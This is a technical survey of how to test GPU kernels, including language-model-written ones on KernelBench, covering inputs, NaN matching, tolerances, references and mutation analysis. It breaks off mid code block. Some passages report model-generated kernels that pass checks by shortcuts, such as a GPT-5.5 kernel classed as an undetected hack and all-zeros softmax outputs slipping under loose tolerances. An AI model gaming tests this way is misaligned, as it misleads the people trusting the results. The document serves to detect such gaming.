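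**Very small values.** Normalizations usually add a constant such as 0.00001 to the variance before taking the square root. For inputs of ±0.001, the variance is 0.000001, so the correct outputs are about ±0.30. A kernel without the constant returns ±1. On ordinary inputs with a variance near 1, their outputs differ by only about 0.000005.

**Subnormals.** Some compiler settings replace subnormal numbers, also called denormals, with zero to save time. In most operations, the resulting error is too small to exceed the absolute tolerance. Division can produce a much larger error, because the reciprocal of 5 × 10⁻³⁹ is 2 × 10³⁸, which fp32 can hold, while the reciprocal of zero is infinity. Shah and Shrestha require a kernel to treat subnormals the same way as its reference.

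A spike, which is a single large value among zeros, makes a skipped element obvious. If the last element is 1,000 and the rest are zero, the correct sum is 1,000, but a kernel that skips the last element returns 0. A spike in the last position of a tile, or the first position of the next, tests those boundaries in the same way.

Spiked and sparse inputs can't replace ordinary random ones. Du and colleagues found 90 planted faults that only dense random inputs caught. A kernel that reads the wrong element of a mostly zero tensor usually reads another zero, so its output doesn't change.

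### How large the inputs can be

Extreme inputs can make correct kernels fail, because the rounding differences from adding numbers in different orders grow with the inputs. For a reduction over 4,096 elements, Du and colleagues found that scaling inputs of both signs by about 300 was enough to push a correct fp32 kernel past KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01. The kernel passed with much larger inputs when they all had the same sign.

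Even on a plain sum, a correct kernel can fail the test when the inputs have random signs. If 4,096 such numbers have a typical size of 300, the running total reaches about 300 × √4,096, or 19,200. Neighbouring fp32 numbers there are about 0.002 apart, and the rounding errors from all the additions typically add up to about 0.02. If the positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, the final sum is close to zero and the tolerance allows an error of only about 0.01, so the kernel fails.

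If the numbers are instead spread evenly between 0 and 300, their sum is about 614,000. The rounding error rises to about 0.5, but the relative tolerance now allows an error of more than 6,000.

The safe magnitude of the inputs also depends on the tolerance. The error in the plain sum grows in proportion to the inputs, so with an absolute tolerance of 0.0001, the limit for inputs of both signs would be near 3 instead of 300. A tester who tightens the tolerance therefore has to recheck the inputs.

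#### The 107 false rejections

Du and colleagues rebuilt Sarkar's fuzzer from its published description, with input magnitudes spread over six powers of ten. The rebuilt fuzzer rejected correct kernels 107 times at the top of that range. This shows that such a range can cause false rejections, but it isn't a fair measure of Sarkar's own fuzzer, which by default draws values between −10 and 10 and rejected no correct kernels.

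Du and colleagues made a similar mistake when they first audited KernelBench-Verified. They assumed that its large inputs were normal random numbers multiplied by 10,000, when the real factor is 3, and correct kernels failed.

Their remedy is to try every input on a known-correct kernel first:

```
for each candidate input:
    run the known-correct kernel and compare it with the reference
    if it fails: discard the input
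    otherwise:   use the input to test new kernels
```

This check is useful even when the person or model choosing the inputs knows about the limit. Du and colleagues gave a language model the safe magnitudes and asked it to write test inputs. The check still rejected 6% of the resulting suites, all because their inputs were too large.

The filter in KernelBench-Verified is weaker because it runs only the reference and checks only for errors, NaN and infinity. It therefore accepts inputs that give finite but unreliable results.

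The known-correct kernel should add numbers in a different order from the reference, because if the two rounded identically, any input would pass. It also has to be robust. If it were a softmax that didn't subtract the row maximum, every row containing 100 would be discarded, and those are the rows that expose the fault.

#### Overflow inside the computation

An intermediate result can overflow even when the final answer is an ordinary number. RMSNorm divides each number by the square root of the mean square of its row. For a row filled with 10³⁰, the exact answer is 1, but the squares are too large for fp32, so a standard kernel divides by infinity and returns 0, while an fp64 reference returns 1. This mismatch is a bug only if the kernel's contract covers inputs that large.

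Inputs of one million are a fair test because their squares fit easily in fp32. Shah and Shrestha found an accepted RMSNorm kernel that returned NaN on such an input.

Li and colleagues met the same ambiguity when they tested their suites on Sarkar's 16 correct kernels. Their boundary-value suite flagged seven of them, while the suite with eight ordinary distributions flagged none. Their full suite also flagged seven, always on fp32 inputs close to overflow. They had not saved the outputs, so they couldn't tell whether the kernels or the inputs caused the failures. Some of the 309 failures they found with boundary values among published kernels may therefore be false rejections too.

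### NaN and infinities

Sarkar tested two ways of adding non-finite values. The "adversarial" inputs were drawn equally from five groups: zeros, numbers near the smallest the dtype can hold, numbers up to a tenth of the largest, numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, and NaN or infinity. The milder version replaced 5% of ordinary elements with NaN, infinity or zero.

| Inputs | Runs on faulty kernels flagged | Runs on correct kernels flagged |
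|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 99% | 94% (120 of 128) |
| 5% replaced | 94% | 73% (93 of 128) |
| Default, −10 to 10 | 71% | 0% |

The checker also flagged almost every run on a correct kernel, so the 99%, though the highest result of any strategy, is little evidence of how well the inputs expose faults. Sarkar traces the false alarms to a rule that failed any output containing NaN, even where the reference also produced NaN. The same rule must have inflated the count for faulty kernels, and Sarkar could not separate real detections from false ones.

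The fix is the matching rule in Shah and Shrestha's verifier, which accepts a NaN wherever the reference also has one. PyTorch's comparison function does this with one extra argument:

```python
torch.allclose(got, want, atol=atol, rtol=rtol, equal_nan=True)
```

`torch.allclose` treats two NaNs as different unless `equal_nan=True` is set. When matching NaNs counted as equal, all seven of Shah and Shrestha's own control kernels passed the test with scattered NaNs and infinities. This comparison also exposes kernels that turn a NaN or infinity into an ordinary number, as about a third of the accepted kernels they audited did.

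Accepting matching NaNs would probably not remove every false alarm from Sarkar's adversarial runs, because those inputs also include numbers close to overflow. Li and colleagues' checker already accepted matching NaNs and still flagged seven of the same correct kernels. Testing non-finite values and very large numbers separately is safer, because a failure then has one likely cause.

A few non-finite values at known positions work better than many scattered ones. In a matrix multiplication, a NaN in row 3 of the left matrix should turn all of row 3 of the output into NaN and leave the other rows unchanged, so one test can check both effects. If 5% of the elements are non-finite, almost every long row contains some. Most of the correct outputs are then NaN or infinite, which leaves few finite values to check for ordinary arithmetic errors.

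Some faults appear only when a non-finite value is multiplied by zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for the running product that fills the output with zeros in advance and stops processing a row once the product reaches exactly 0. On the benchmark's inputs this happens after roughly 100 of 32,768 elements, and the kernel ran 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues classify it as a hack that their four versions did not detect. The shortcut is correct for finite inputs, but zero times infinity is NaN, so a row that contains a zero followed by an infinity exposes the fault. The speedup also depends on the values, because the kernel has to process every element of a row whose product never reaches zero, such as a row of ones.

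## Comparing outputs with a reference

After choosing the inputs, a tester needs a way to decide whether each output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys the options. For kernels, the usual one is differential testing, which runs two programs on the same input and compares their outputs. Engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation used it in the 1990s to test C compilers. They gave comparable compilers the same mechanically generated programs. If the results differed, or if one compiler crashed or never finished, they had only a possible bug, because a disagreement doesn't show which compiler is wrong.

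According to Vu and Tan, nearly all GPU kernels now ship with a test that compares their output with a reference. The test accepts small differences because correct kernels round differently. Vu and Tan found 82 bugs in kernel libraries, which shows that faults still get through. How much a test can detect depends on the reference, the tolerance, and any added checks that need neither.

### Which reference to use

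The simplest reference is the same PyTorch operation in the same dtype. This suits a kernel that has to replace that operation, but PyTorch's result also contains rounding error. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, gives an example from Liger, a library of Triton kernels for training language models. For one element of a bf16 gradient, an fp64 computation returned about 0.00146491. Liger's kernel returned 0.00146484, while PyTorch's bf16 version returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. A test against PyTorch would therefore reject the accurate kernel. In this study, tests with PyTorch's default tolerances flagged 24% of the runs of correct Liger kernels, often for this reason. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (2026) describes another mismatch caused by rounding in the reference rather than a defect in the optimized kernel.

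An fp64 reference avoids most of this error. Sarkar's fuzzer uses one to check outputs against the mathematics, and Sarkar doesn't claim that the reference reproduces the behaviour of any particular library.

Sometimes users need a kernel to match an existing library's behaviour, including its rounding. Liger's developers changed their kernel for GEGLU, an activation function, to round an intermediate result at the same point as the version in Hugging Face, a widely used model library, even though the old kernel was more accurate. Both kernels pass a test against fp64, but the old one can fail a test against the Hugging Face version. The right reference depends on whether the kernel is required to be accurate or to agree with existing software.

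Running several implementations helps to explain a mismatch:

| Outputs on one input | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Kernel and fp64 agree, PyTorch in the kernel's dtype differs | PyTorch's version is imprecise |
| PyTorch and fp64 agree, kernel differs | The kernel is wrong or too imprecise |
| Kernel and PyTorch agree, fp64 differs | Both lose precision here, or they share a mistake |
| All three differ | The input or the task magnifies rounding errors |

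Agreement is weaker evidence when the implementations share code. If two programs call the same matrix library, an error in that library affects both.

The reference and the kernel also need the same weights. Many KernelBench tasks create random weights when the program constructs the model, so the tester has to reset the random seed immediately before constructing each version. Agarwal and colleagues once omitted this step and measured errors of 140% in three convolution kernels that were correct to within bf16 rounding.

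### Two KernelBench tasks with unreliable references

Du and colleagues found two KernelBench tasks in which the official fp32 reference fails the benchmark's own check when compared with the same program in fp64 at a tolerance of 0.01. Both are among the 50 whole-network tasks.

The first is a version of Mamba2, a network that processes sequences. It adds up random parameters and takes exponentials of the totals, and its outputs reach 10²⁰. An exponential turns an absolute error in its input into a relative error in its output, so an error of 0.01 in a total changes the result by 1%. The fp32 and fp64 outputs differed by more than the tolerance at 352 positions.

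The second, an image network called UNetSoftmax, repeatedly applies softmax and then batch normalization. If the softmax outputs are nearly equal, their standard deviation is tiny, and batch normalization magnifies their rounding errors when it divides by it. With PyTorch's default stabilizing constant of 0.00001, one normalization can magnify an error up to 316 times, and the network contains several. The fp32 reference differed from the fp64 result by as much as 0.74, with 9,379 values outside the tolerance. A replacement that Du and colleagues had rejected was closer to the fp32 reference than that reference was to the fp64 result.

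No fp32 kernel can be meaningfully scored on these tasks, so Du and colleagues call the scores noise. The filter that Zhang and colleagues used kept both tasks because values as large as 10²⁰ still count as finite. A better filter would run every reference in fp32 and fp64 before testing any kernel, and drop or repair the tasks where the two results disagree.

### Why an all-zeros softmax passes

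The outputs of softmax sum to 1, so in a row of 393,216 elements they average about 0.0000025. An absolute tolerance of 0.01 is about 4,000 times that average, and a kernel that returns only zeros passes every test.

All zeros can also pass on much shorter rows. For inputs between 0 and 1, the largest softmax output in a long row of n elements is about 1.58/n, so all zeros pass at a tolerance of 0.01 once a row has more than about 160 elements, and at 0.0001 once it has more than about 16,000. Log-softmax, which returns the logarithms of the same numbers, is much easier to check because its outputs on the longest rows are near −13. Du and colleagues found that 28 planted faults in softmax went undetected because of the tolerance, compared with nine in log-softmax.

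These are the four single-operation tasks in which Agarwal and colleagues found this problem:

| Task | Largest correct output | Zeros pass at 0.0001 | Zeros pass at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | Yes | Yes |
| Dividing a tensor by its norm | 0.00004 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum along a dimension | 0.0036 | No | Yes |
| Dividing each row by its norm | 0.0068 | No | Yes |

Their model's two faulty softmax kernels passed for this reason. KernelBench's separate check for cheating also accepted them, because it searches for calls to existing libraries and they made none. The model sampled its answers with some randomness and got no reward for speed, so a faulty kernel can fall within the tolerance by accident.

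Their remedy is to measure the error relative to the output as a whole. With y for the reference output and ŷ for the kernel's, a kernel must satisfy both of these conditions:

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ < 0.02  
max|ŷ − y| / max|y| < 0.05

Here ‖y‖ is the norm of the whole output. For an all-zeros output, both ratios are exactly 1, however small the correct values are. The kernel that applied softmax to separate chunks produced outputs about 384 times too large, so both ratios were in the hundreds.

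Each condition catches errors that the other misses. If a kernel leaves one of 4,096 rows at zero and the rows are of similar size, the first ratio is 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, which passes, but the second is close to 1 and fails. Both conditions can miss errors in small values when the output also contains very large ones, so such an output still needs an error limit for each element.

This defect is easy to repeat. When Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 new tasks for recommendation systems, the largest correct output in the draft of one task was 0.0125, barely above the bf16 tolerance. After they rescaled that task's initial values, the largest output in every task was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

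### Fixed tolerances

Most tests use one relative and one absolute tolerance per dtype. PyTorch's `assert_close` defaults to a relative tolerance of 0.016 for bf16, 0.001 for fp16 and 0.0000013 for fp32, with an absolute tolerance of 0.00001 for all three. Per-dtype tolerances are convenient, but the error of a correct kernel also depends on the operation and the input.

When Zhang and colleagues tightened their fp32 tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, while the average speedup of the accepted kernels rose from 0.90 to 1.25, even though no kernel had become faster. According to Zhang and colleagues, the tighter tolerance mostly removed tasks that add up many numbers, where ordinary rounding errors approach 0.0001, and the remaining tasks had higher speedups.

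Developers usually respond to such failures by loosening the test. Shi searched the history of 11 kernel libraries and estimated that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test in vLLM, a program for serving language models, used tolerances of 0.5 at most of its settings and compared only one channel of the output. It missed a bug that made the kernel read from the wrong memory offset. The fix for that bug also lowered the tolerances to between 0.005 and 0.01.

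A fixed tolerance must be loose enough for the hardest input in the test suite, which makes it too loose for the rest. For one normalization gradient in bf16, Shi found that correct kernels needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on rows whose values were close to zero. A single tolerance for both would be 20 times looser than necessary on the ordinary inputs.

A purely relative tolerance can make correct outputs look wrong when the reference value is close to zero. Agarwal and colleagues divided each error by the reference value, replacing any divisor below 10⁻¹² with 10⁻¹², and three correct convolutions appeared to be wrong by a factor of 10¹¹.

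### Tolerances calibrated on correct kernels

Another approach is to set the tolerance from the measured errors of a correct kernel. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) recorded the largest error in each test of a correct kernel, then set the absolute tolerance for that operation and dtype to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors.

Most of the new tolerances were far below the old ones:

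| Operation | Dtype | Old tolerance | Calibrated tolerance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | fp16 | 0.05 | 0.000023 | 2,184 |
| Softmax | fp16 | 0.02 | 0.000023 | 874 |
| Matrix multiplication | fp32 | 0.05 | 0.00092 | 55 |
| Layer normalization | fp32 | 0.0001 | 0.000014 | 7 |

On seven kernels with planted bugs, the new tolerances raised detection from 73.2% (1,805 of 2,467 tests) to 82.4% (2,034). False alarms rose from 0 to 20 of 1,882 tests of correct kernels. Much of the gain came from the softmax kernel that fills spare lanes with 0 instead of −∞. In fp16, the share of its tests that failed rose from 28% to 66%. In fp32, it stayed at 61%, probably because many of the remaining rows had no spare lane. Detection barely rose for kernels that are wrong on nearly every input, such as a GELU without its factor of 0.5, because the old tolerances already caught them.

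The false-alarm rate of 1.1% is optimistic because Sarkar measured it on the same runs used to set the tolerances. Shi set tolerances the same way for kernels from three libraries, then tested them on later runs. The false-alarm rate was between 31% and 41%, and at least 90% on rows with values close to zero. Part of the difference comes from the reference, since Sarkar used fp64 and Shi's main comparison used PyTorch in the kernel's dtype. Variants that included an fp64 reference still had false-alarm rates between 23% and 54%. Calibration therefore works only if later inputs resemble those used to set the tolerances, and it requires a correct kernel for each operation.

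### Tolerances derived from rounding error

Shah and Shrestha calculate a tolerance instead, so they don't need earlier runs:

tolerance ≈ 4 · ε · √N · scale

Here ε is the gap between 1 and the next number in the format, N is the number of terms in the sum, and scale adjusts for the size of the values. The formula uses a square root because rounding errors go in both directions and partly cancel. If 4,096 additions each cause an error of similar size, the total error is typically about 64 times a single error, and 4,096 times in the worst case.

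For N = 4,096 in fp32, with a scale of 1:

4 × 0.000000119 × 64 × 1 = 0.0000305

Shah and Shrestha use a threshold of 0.000031 for their check of summation order. In their calibration, a correct kernel had a relative error of 0.00000029 and the smallest real fault they considered had one of 0.0024, so the threshold leaves a wide margin on both sides. KernelBench's older tolerance of 0.01 is about 330 times larger than this threshold.

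The formula also catches the row sum that omits its last number, which is 0.60 in a total near 500. With the total as the scale, the allowance for 1,000 terms is about 0.0075, and the error is 80 times that.

For very long sums, the formula can be too loose. With 1,048,576 terms and the same choice of scale, it allows an error of 0.0005 times the total, which is looser than KernelBench's current fp32 setting of 0.0001. The formula describes one long chain of additions, but parallel kernels sum many short pieces separately and then combine the results, so each number passes through fewer additions and the error is usually much smaller.

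Before relying on the square root, a tester should check that ε describes the format of the running total and that errors cancel. For a bf16 kernel with an fp32 total, using bf16's ε of 0.0078 gives a tolerance of 2 for 4,096 terms, which is useless at a scale of 1. The tester should use fp32's ε and add an allowance for rounding the final output to bf16. On both GPUs that Shi tested, the matrix-multiplication units rounded their totals towards zero, so the errors accumulated in one direction instead of cancelling.

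### A separate limit for each output

Shi's program, numoracle, calculates an error limit for each output element. The tester writes a reference that specifies the format to which the kernel rounds each intermediate result, but not the order of additions. The program runs the reference in fp64 and tracks how much rounding could have changed each number. For the sum of 300, 5 and −300, for example, the limit depends on the total magnitude of the terms, 605, rather than on the result, 5.

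The study compared this method with fixed rules on kernels from Liger, vLLM and a third library, Unsloth. It also planted single faults in copies of those kernels. The totals for all three libraries are:

| Rule | Correct runs flagged, of 3,600 | Planted faults caught, of 124 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's default tolerances | 1,210 (34%) | 59 |
| Both tolerances 0.01 | 208 (6%) | 76 |
| A formula proposed for AMD's kernel library | 646 (18%) | 83 |
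| numoracle | 0 | 116 |

A fault counted as caught only if the rule rejected the faulty kernel and accepted the correct one on the same input. PyTorch's strict defaults did badly because they rejected every run of the correct vLLM kernels.

Some of numoracle's advantage comes from its fp64 reference, because the fixed rules compared kernels with PyTorch in the kernel's dtype. To isolate the reference's effect, Shi tuned fixed tolerances against fp64. Tuned on the test inputs and the planted faults themselves, these tolerances caught 51 of 53 faults in Liger without a false alarm, while numoracle caught 50. On rows with values close to zero, however, the same tolerances flagged 52% of correct runs, and numoracle flagged none. A fixed tolerance can therefore work well on a known set of inputs but flag correct kernels when the inputs change.

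The tighter limits can catch rounding faults that default tolerances miss. The bf16 numbers on either side of 1.007 are 1 and 1.0078. A correct kernel rounds to 1.0078, while one that drops the extra digits stores 1. That error of 0.007 is well within PyTorch's default bf16 tolerance of 0.016 but exceeds 0.0039, the largest error correct rounding can produce here. The program caught all 11 faults of this type in Liger, while the best fixed rule caught three.

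These limits take work to set up. References for Liger's kernels need 10 to 29 lines each, and the tester must also know where the kernel should round, which may never have been specified for a generated kernel. A check typically takes about 80 times as long as the kernel, though that is only 5 to 14 milliseconds. When numoracle can't rule out an overflow, it returns "inconclusive."

Even an ideal tolerance accepts a wrong kernel if a correct kernel could have produced the same output. For example, misplacing the stabilizing constant in a normalization changes ordinary outputs by about one part in a million, which is less than bf16 can represent. Testing with rows of tiny values instead exposes this fault. Two other faults affected the losses of individual rows in a kernel that returned only their average. Shi detected both by requesting the separate losses.

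### Checks that need no tolerance

It makes sense to check properties that must match exactly before comparing values within a tolerance. The output's shape comes first, because `torch.allclose` broadcasts a smaller tensor to match a larger one, so a kernel that returns a single 0 would match a reference full of zeros. The output's dtype and the positions of its NaNs and infinities can also be compared exactly, and the tolerance then applies only to the remaining finite numbers.

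**Shared outputs.** A kernel can save the time needed to allocate memory by returning the same tensor from every call. Each result is correct until the next call overwrites it. Shah and Shrestha found a matrix-multiplication kernel that did this and had a recorded speedup of 4.04x. The test keeps one result while the kernel computes another:

```python
first = kernel(a)
saved = first.clone()              # an independent copy
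second = kernel(b)                 # different input, same shape
assert torch.equal(first, saved)   # fails if the second call overwrote it
```

The inputs need finite outputs here, because `torch.equal` treats two NaNs as different.

**Leftover memory.** Vu and Tan describe kernels that add their results to an output that was never set to zero, so the answer includes whatever the memory held before. The test passes if that memory happens to contain zeros. Filling new memory with NaN makes the fault obvious and also exposes kernels that write only part of their output. Calling `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` makes PyTorch do this for tensors that it allocates without initial values.

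**Repeated runs.** If threads read data before other threads have finished writing it, the result can change from run to run. Shah and Shrestha's comparison of five runs can catch this. *RESOLVE* (2026) extends such a comparison from the output to all of memory. After each run, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the memory's contents, instead of storing a full copy. Differences between hashes can reveal unstable writes outside the output. The method still misses a stray write that puts the same value in the same place every time.

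If a kernel's contract requires identical results from repeated runs, any difference between runs is a fault. Identical results don't prove that the kernel is correct, though, because a kernel that always returns zeros would also pass this check.

### Metamorphic checks

A metamorphic check compares a kernel's outputs on two related inputs, so it needs no reference. For example, adding the same constant to every element of a row leaves its softmax unchanged, because this multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

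Adding 11 to each element of the row [−1, −2, −3] gives [10, 9, 8], and a correct softmax kernel returns 0.665 for the first element of both rows. A kernel that fills a spare lane with 0 returns 0.237 for the first row and 0.665 for the second, so comparing them reveals the bug without a known correct answer. Adding 101 instead gives [100, 99, 98], which causes an fp32 overflow in a kernel that doesn't subtract the row's maximum.

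Whole numbers are a good choice here because adding 11 to them causes no rounding. A deterministic kernel that subtracts the maximum then works with the same differences both times and should return identical bits. Several other relations are also exact or nearly so:

| Operation | Relation | A fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x | The kernel returns its input, so the left side is 2x |
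| Matrix multiplication | Doubling one matrix doubles the result, barring overflow and subnormals | The kernel returns a stored answer |
| Row sum | Moving the last row to the top moves its sum | The kernel skips the last row |

Many wrong softmax kernels still give the same output when a constant is added to every input. One that returns all zeros does, and so does one Agarwal and colleagues found that processes chunks of a row separately. They therefore also check that each row sums to 1. Both of their faulty kernels fail this check, with row sums of 384 and 0.0026. A kernel that always returns 1/n, where n is the row length, would pass both checks, so they supplement a reference but don't replace it. They are most useful when the reference is slow or unreliable.

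### Published kernels inside real models

None of these tests measures how an accepted error affects the program that uses the kernel. To study this, Wang, Ni and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong put 1,160 published kernels from CUDA-L1 and the KernelBench leaderboard into 13 real models in three numerical precisions (*Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, 2026).

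Of 2,739 kernel replacements, 55.28% changed at least one of the model's outputs, though accuracy usually changed little. Even a correct kernel can change an output. A language model picks each word by comparing scores, and if two scores are nearly equal, adding numbers in a different order can change which word it picks.

In 11 replacements, however, accuracy fell by more than 50%. The worst case was Gemma-4-E4B, a Google language model, whose score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, dropped from 67.0% to 5.5%. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model probably no longer gave usable answers to most questions. A drop this large could come from a kernel that is wrong on the model's shapes or values, or from small errors that build up across layers.

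Wang and colleagues studied small errors on their own by adding controlled disturbances to the outputs of individual operations in 6,928 further tests. In the larger Gemma-4-12B, running in fp16, disturbing the normalization after attention changed the model's output on 73.6% of MMLU questions. A disturbance of the same magnitude in the final layer, which scores the possible next words, changed none. This is probably because later layers can magnify an error in the normalization, while an error in the final scores matters only if it changes their ranking.

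One tolerance per dtype can't reflect this difference, because the two operations ran in the same format in the same model. A derived tolerance can't either, because it limits the kernel's error without measuring how sensitive the model is to that error. A developer who knows where a kernel will run can measure that sensitivity by comparing the whole model's accuracy before and after swapping it in. Repeating the comparison with another correct kernel shows how many of the changed outputs come from ordinary rounding.

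## Measuring how many faults a suite detects

After choosing inputs and a tolerance, a tester can estimate how many faults the suite would miss by planting known faults in correct kernels and counting how many it catches. Software engineers have done this since the 1970s and call it mutation analysis.

### Mutation analysis, step by step

A mutant is a copy of a correct kernel with one deliberate fault. A suite kills a mutant by rejecting it. The procedure is:

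1. Take a kernel known to be correct.
2. Copy it and change one thing, such as a `+` to a `-`.
3. Discard the copy if it doesn't compile or behaves exactly like the original.
4. Look for a witness, a valid input on which the mutant fails and the original passes.
5. Repeat for many changes and many kernels.
6. Run the suite on every mutant that has a witness, and report the share it kills.

Some changes have no effect. In a loop that counts from 0 to n in steps of one, replacing `i < n` with `i != n` gives the same program. No test can kill such an equivalent mutant, so counting it would lower every suite's score. The usual formula, given for example in *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021), removes equivalent mutants from the total:

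score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Nobody can identify every equivalent mutant, which is why step 4 requires a witness.

Suppose a kernel sums rows in tiles of 256, and the benchmark's rows hold 1,024 random numbers between 0 and 1. The table shows which inputs kill which mutants with both tolerances at 0.01. The spike input is all zeros except the last element of the first row, which is 1,000.

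| Change to the kernel | Random, 1,024 columns | Random, 1,000 columns | Spike, 1,024 columns | All 100s, 1,024 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts instead of adding | Killed | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| Rounds the number of tiles down | – | Killed | – | – |
| Stops one element early | – | – | Killed | – |
| Starts the total at 1 | – | – | Killed | – |
| Stores the result in fp16 | – | – | – | Killed |

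The benchmark's own input kills one of the five mutants, and drawing new random numbers for it doesn't kill any more. The other three inputs together kill all five. A table like this is called a kill matrix, and it lets you score any combination of its inputs without running the kernels again.

### Planting 10,303 faults

KernelBench's references call NVIDIA libraries whose source code is closed, so there is nothing to mutate. Du and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, write a plain CUDA version of each task, and accepted it only if it matched the reference on every set of test inputs. They then applied 124 rewriting rules to 189 of these kernels, covering single operations and short sequences. (The paper also gives the number of tasks as 188, and its appendix lists 120 distinct rules.)

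| Stage | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Generated | 10,303 |
| Did not compile | −1,594 |
| Duplicates of another mutant | −279 |
| Equivalent to the original | −177 |
| Distinct mutants | 8,253 |
| No witness found | −869 |
| Mutants with a witness | 7,384 |

Comparing the compiled code identified duplicate and equivalent mutants, since identical machine code behaves identically. Some of the 869 mutants without a witness may also be equivalent. Others are real faults that comparing outputs cannot reveal, such as a write outside the output that lands in unused memory.

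Compiling each mutant through PyTorch takes about 200 seconds, so compiling all of them would take 24 days. A faster compiler interface reduced this to 84 milliseconds each, or about 14 minutes in total. The whole study took around 30 hours on one H100 GPU, which is short enough for a benchmark's maintainers to repeat it after changing their check.

### What five random draws miss

KernelBench's five draws, at a tolerance of 0.01, killed 6,136 of the 7,384 mutants and missed 1,248, or 16.9%. The rate varies widely between tasks. Half of them miss less than about 10% of their faults, while the worst, mostly transposed convolutions and reductions, miss 40% to 73%. The number of missed faults in each family follows from the published percentages:

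| Family | Example | Faults | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | `+` becomes `-` | 3,349 | about 291 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Two dimensions swapped | 749 | about 108 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Wrong choice between tied values | 858 | about 128 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | A guard deleted | 1,735 | about 397 | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | A barrier removed | 400 | about 111 | 27.8% |
| Precision | A result rounded to fp16 | 271 | about 213 | 78.6% |

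Random inputs expose most arithmetic faults because a wrong operator usually changes nearly every output. The faults they miss affect a quantity that has little effect on the output for the benchmark's inputs. For example, one mutant subtracts a normalization's stabilizing constant of 0.00001 instead of adding it. Numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a variance of about 0.083, so this changes the output by only about 0.01%. On a row whose variance is below 0.00001, the same mutant takes the square root of a negative number and returns NaN.

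An indexing fault reads or writes the wrong element. A kernel that uses the wrong dimension of a matrix still gives the correct result if that dimension equals the right one. Another fault makes a search for the largest element return the wrong position only when that element is in the last row, which rarely happens with random numbers.

Semantic faults change the function the kernel computes. One such fault, setting an initial value to 1 instead of 0, went undetected in 44 of 151 cases. In a sum near 500, the extra 1 is an error of only 0.2%.

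Boundary faults make up almost a third of all the misses, more than any other family. Many escape because the benchmark's sizes divide evenly into blocks, and some because their errors fall within the tolerance. For example, one pooling task averages windows of 121 numbers, and a kernel that leaves out the last number is off by about 0.83%, just within the 1% tolerance. A tighter tolerance or a much larger value in the last position would expose this fault, but new sizes would not.

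Synchronization faults involve barriers, the instructions that make each thread in a block wait for the others. Without a barrier, a thread may read shared memory before another thread has updated it. On small, evenly divided workloads, the threads often happen to finish in the right order. Even when they don't, random old values resemble random new ones, so the error can be too small for the test to detect. Suppose a matrix multiplication adds 4,096 products of random numbers between 0 and 1, for a total near 1,024. If a thread uses 32 old numbers from the previous tile, the total typically changes by about 1.3, which is within the test's tolerance of about 10.

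The precision figure comes mostly from one rule, which rounds a result to fp16 before storing it. The check missed 169 of the 183 mutants this rule produced, and about half of the other 88 precision faults. Rounding to fp16 changes an ordinary number by at most 0.05%, so a tolerance of 1% can't detect it in a final output unless the number is large enough to become infinite. KernelBench's current fp32 tolerance of 0.0001 can detect the rounding once outputs exceed about 0.5.

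The overall figure of 16.9% also depends on the mix of mutants. Arithmetic faults make up 45% of the total because kernels contain so many plus, minus and multiplication signs for the rules to change. If every family counted equally, the check would miss 28%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many wrong kernels pass the benchmark, because nobody knows whether language models make these mistakes in the same proportions.

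#### Faults inside whole networks

Du and colleagues repeated the measurement on 48 of KernelBench's 50 whole-network tasks, leaving out the two with unreliable references. The check missed 17.3% of 8,519 faults with a witness. The true share is probably higher, because they searched for witnesses much less thoroughly than in the smaller tasks. Of all distinct mutants, with or without a witness, 43.0% passed the check, compared with 25.7% in the smaller tasks.

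In VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, 90% of the mutants passed, compared with only 11% in ResNet-18, which normalizes its values after each convolution. A likely reason is that PyTorch's default random weights shrink the signal at each layer. Without normalization to restore the signal, the effect of an early fault is too small by the last layer to exceed the tolerance.

### Where KernelBench-Verified's gain comes from

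Zhang and colleagues improved KernelBench's check in two ways, with four scaled versions of each input and an fp32 tolerance of 0.001. They could not say how many of the extra failures came from each. Du and colleagues scored both changes on 8,215 mutants from 235 tasks, including whole networks. Detection rose by 8.5 percentage points, of which 4.0 came from the inputs and 4.5 from the tolerance. (Some faults would fall to either change alone, so the split may depend on which one comes first in the calculation.)

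For linear operations such as sums, it is easy to see why scaling adds little. Multiplying the inputs by 3 multiplies both the output y and the error e by 3, so at the original tolerance the kernel passes if

3e ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 · 3|y|

Dividing by 3 gives e ≤ 0.0033 + 0.01·|y|, which lowers only the absolute tolerance. The factor 0.01 raises the absolute tolerance to 1, and negation changes nothing. For these operations, using all four versions therefore has the same effect as lowering the absolute tolerance. The versions help more with operations that treat negative, large or tiny numbers differently.

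Adding more scaling factors would not expose the remaining shape and index faults, because no scaling factor can make a leftover tile run or make two equal dimensions different. Tightening the tolerance also helps less than it did, because KernelBench's current fp32 tolerance is already ten times tighter than KernelBench-Verified's.

If a kernel is required to work at only one exact shape, a mutant that fails only at other shapes is correct. Du and colleagues count such mutants as faults, and their totals don't show how many there are, so the miss rate under that requirement could be lower than 16.9%.

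### Choosing two inputs per task

Once a kill matrix exists, a simple procedure can pick a small suite from it:

```
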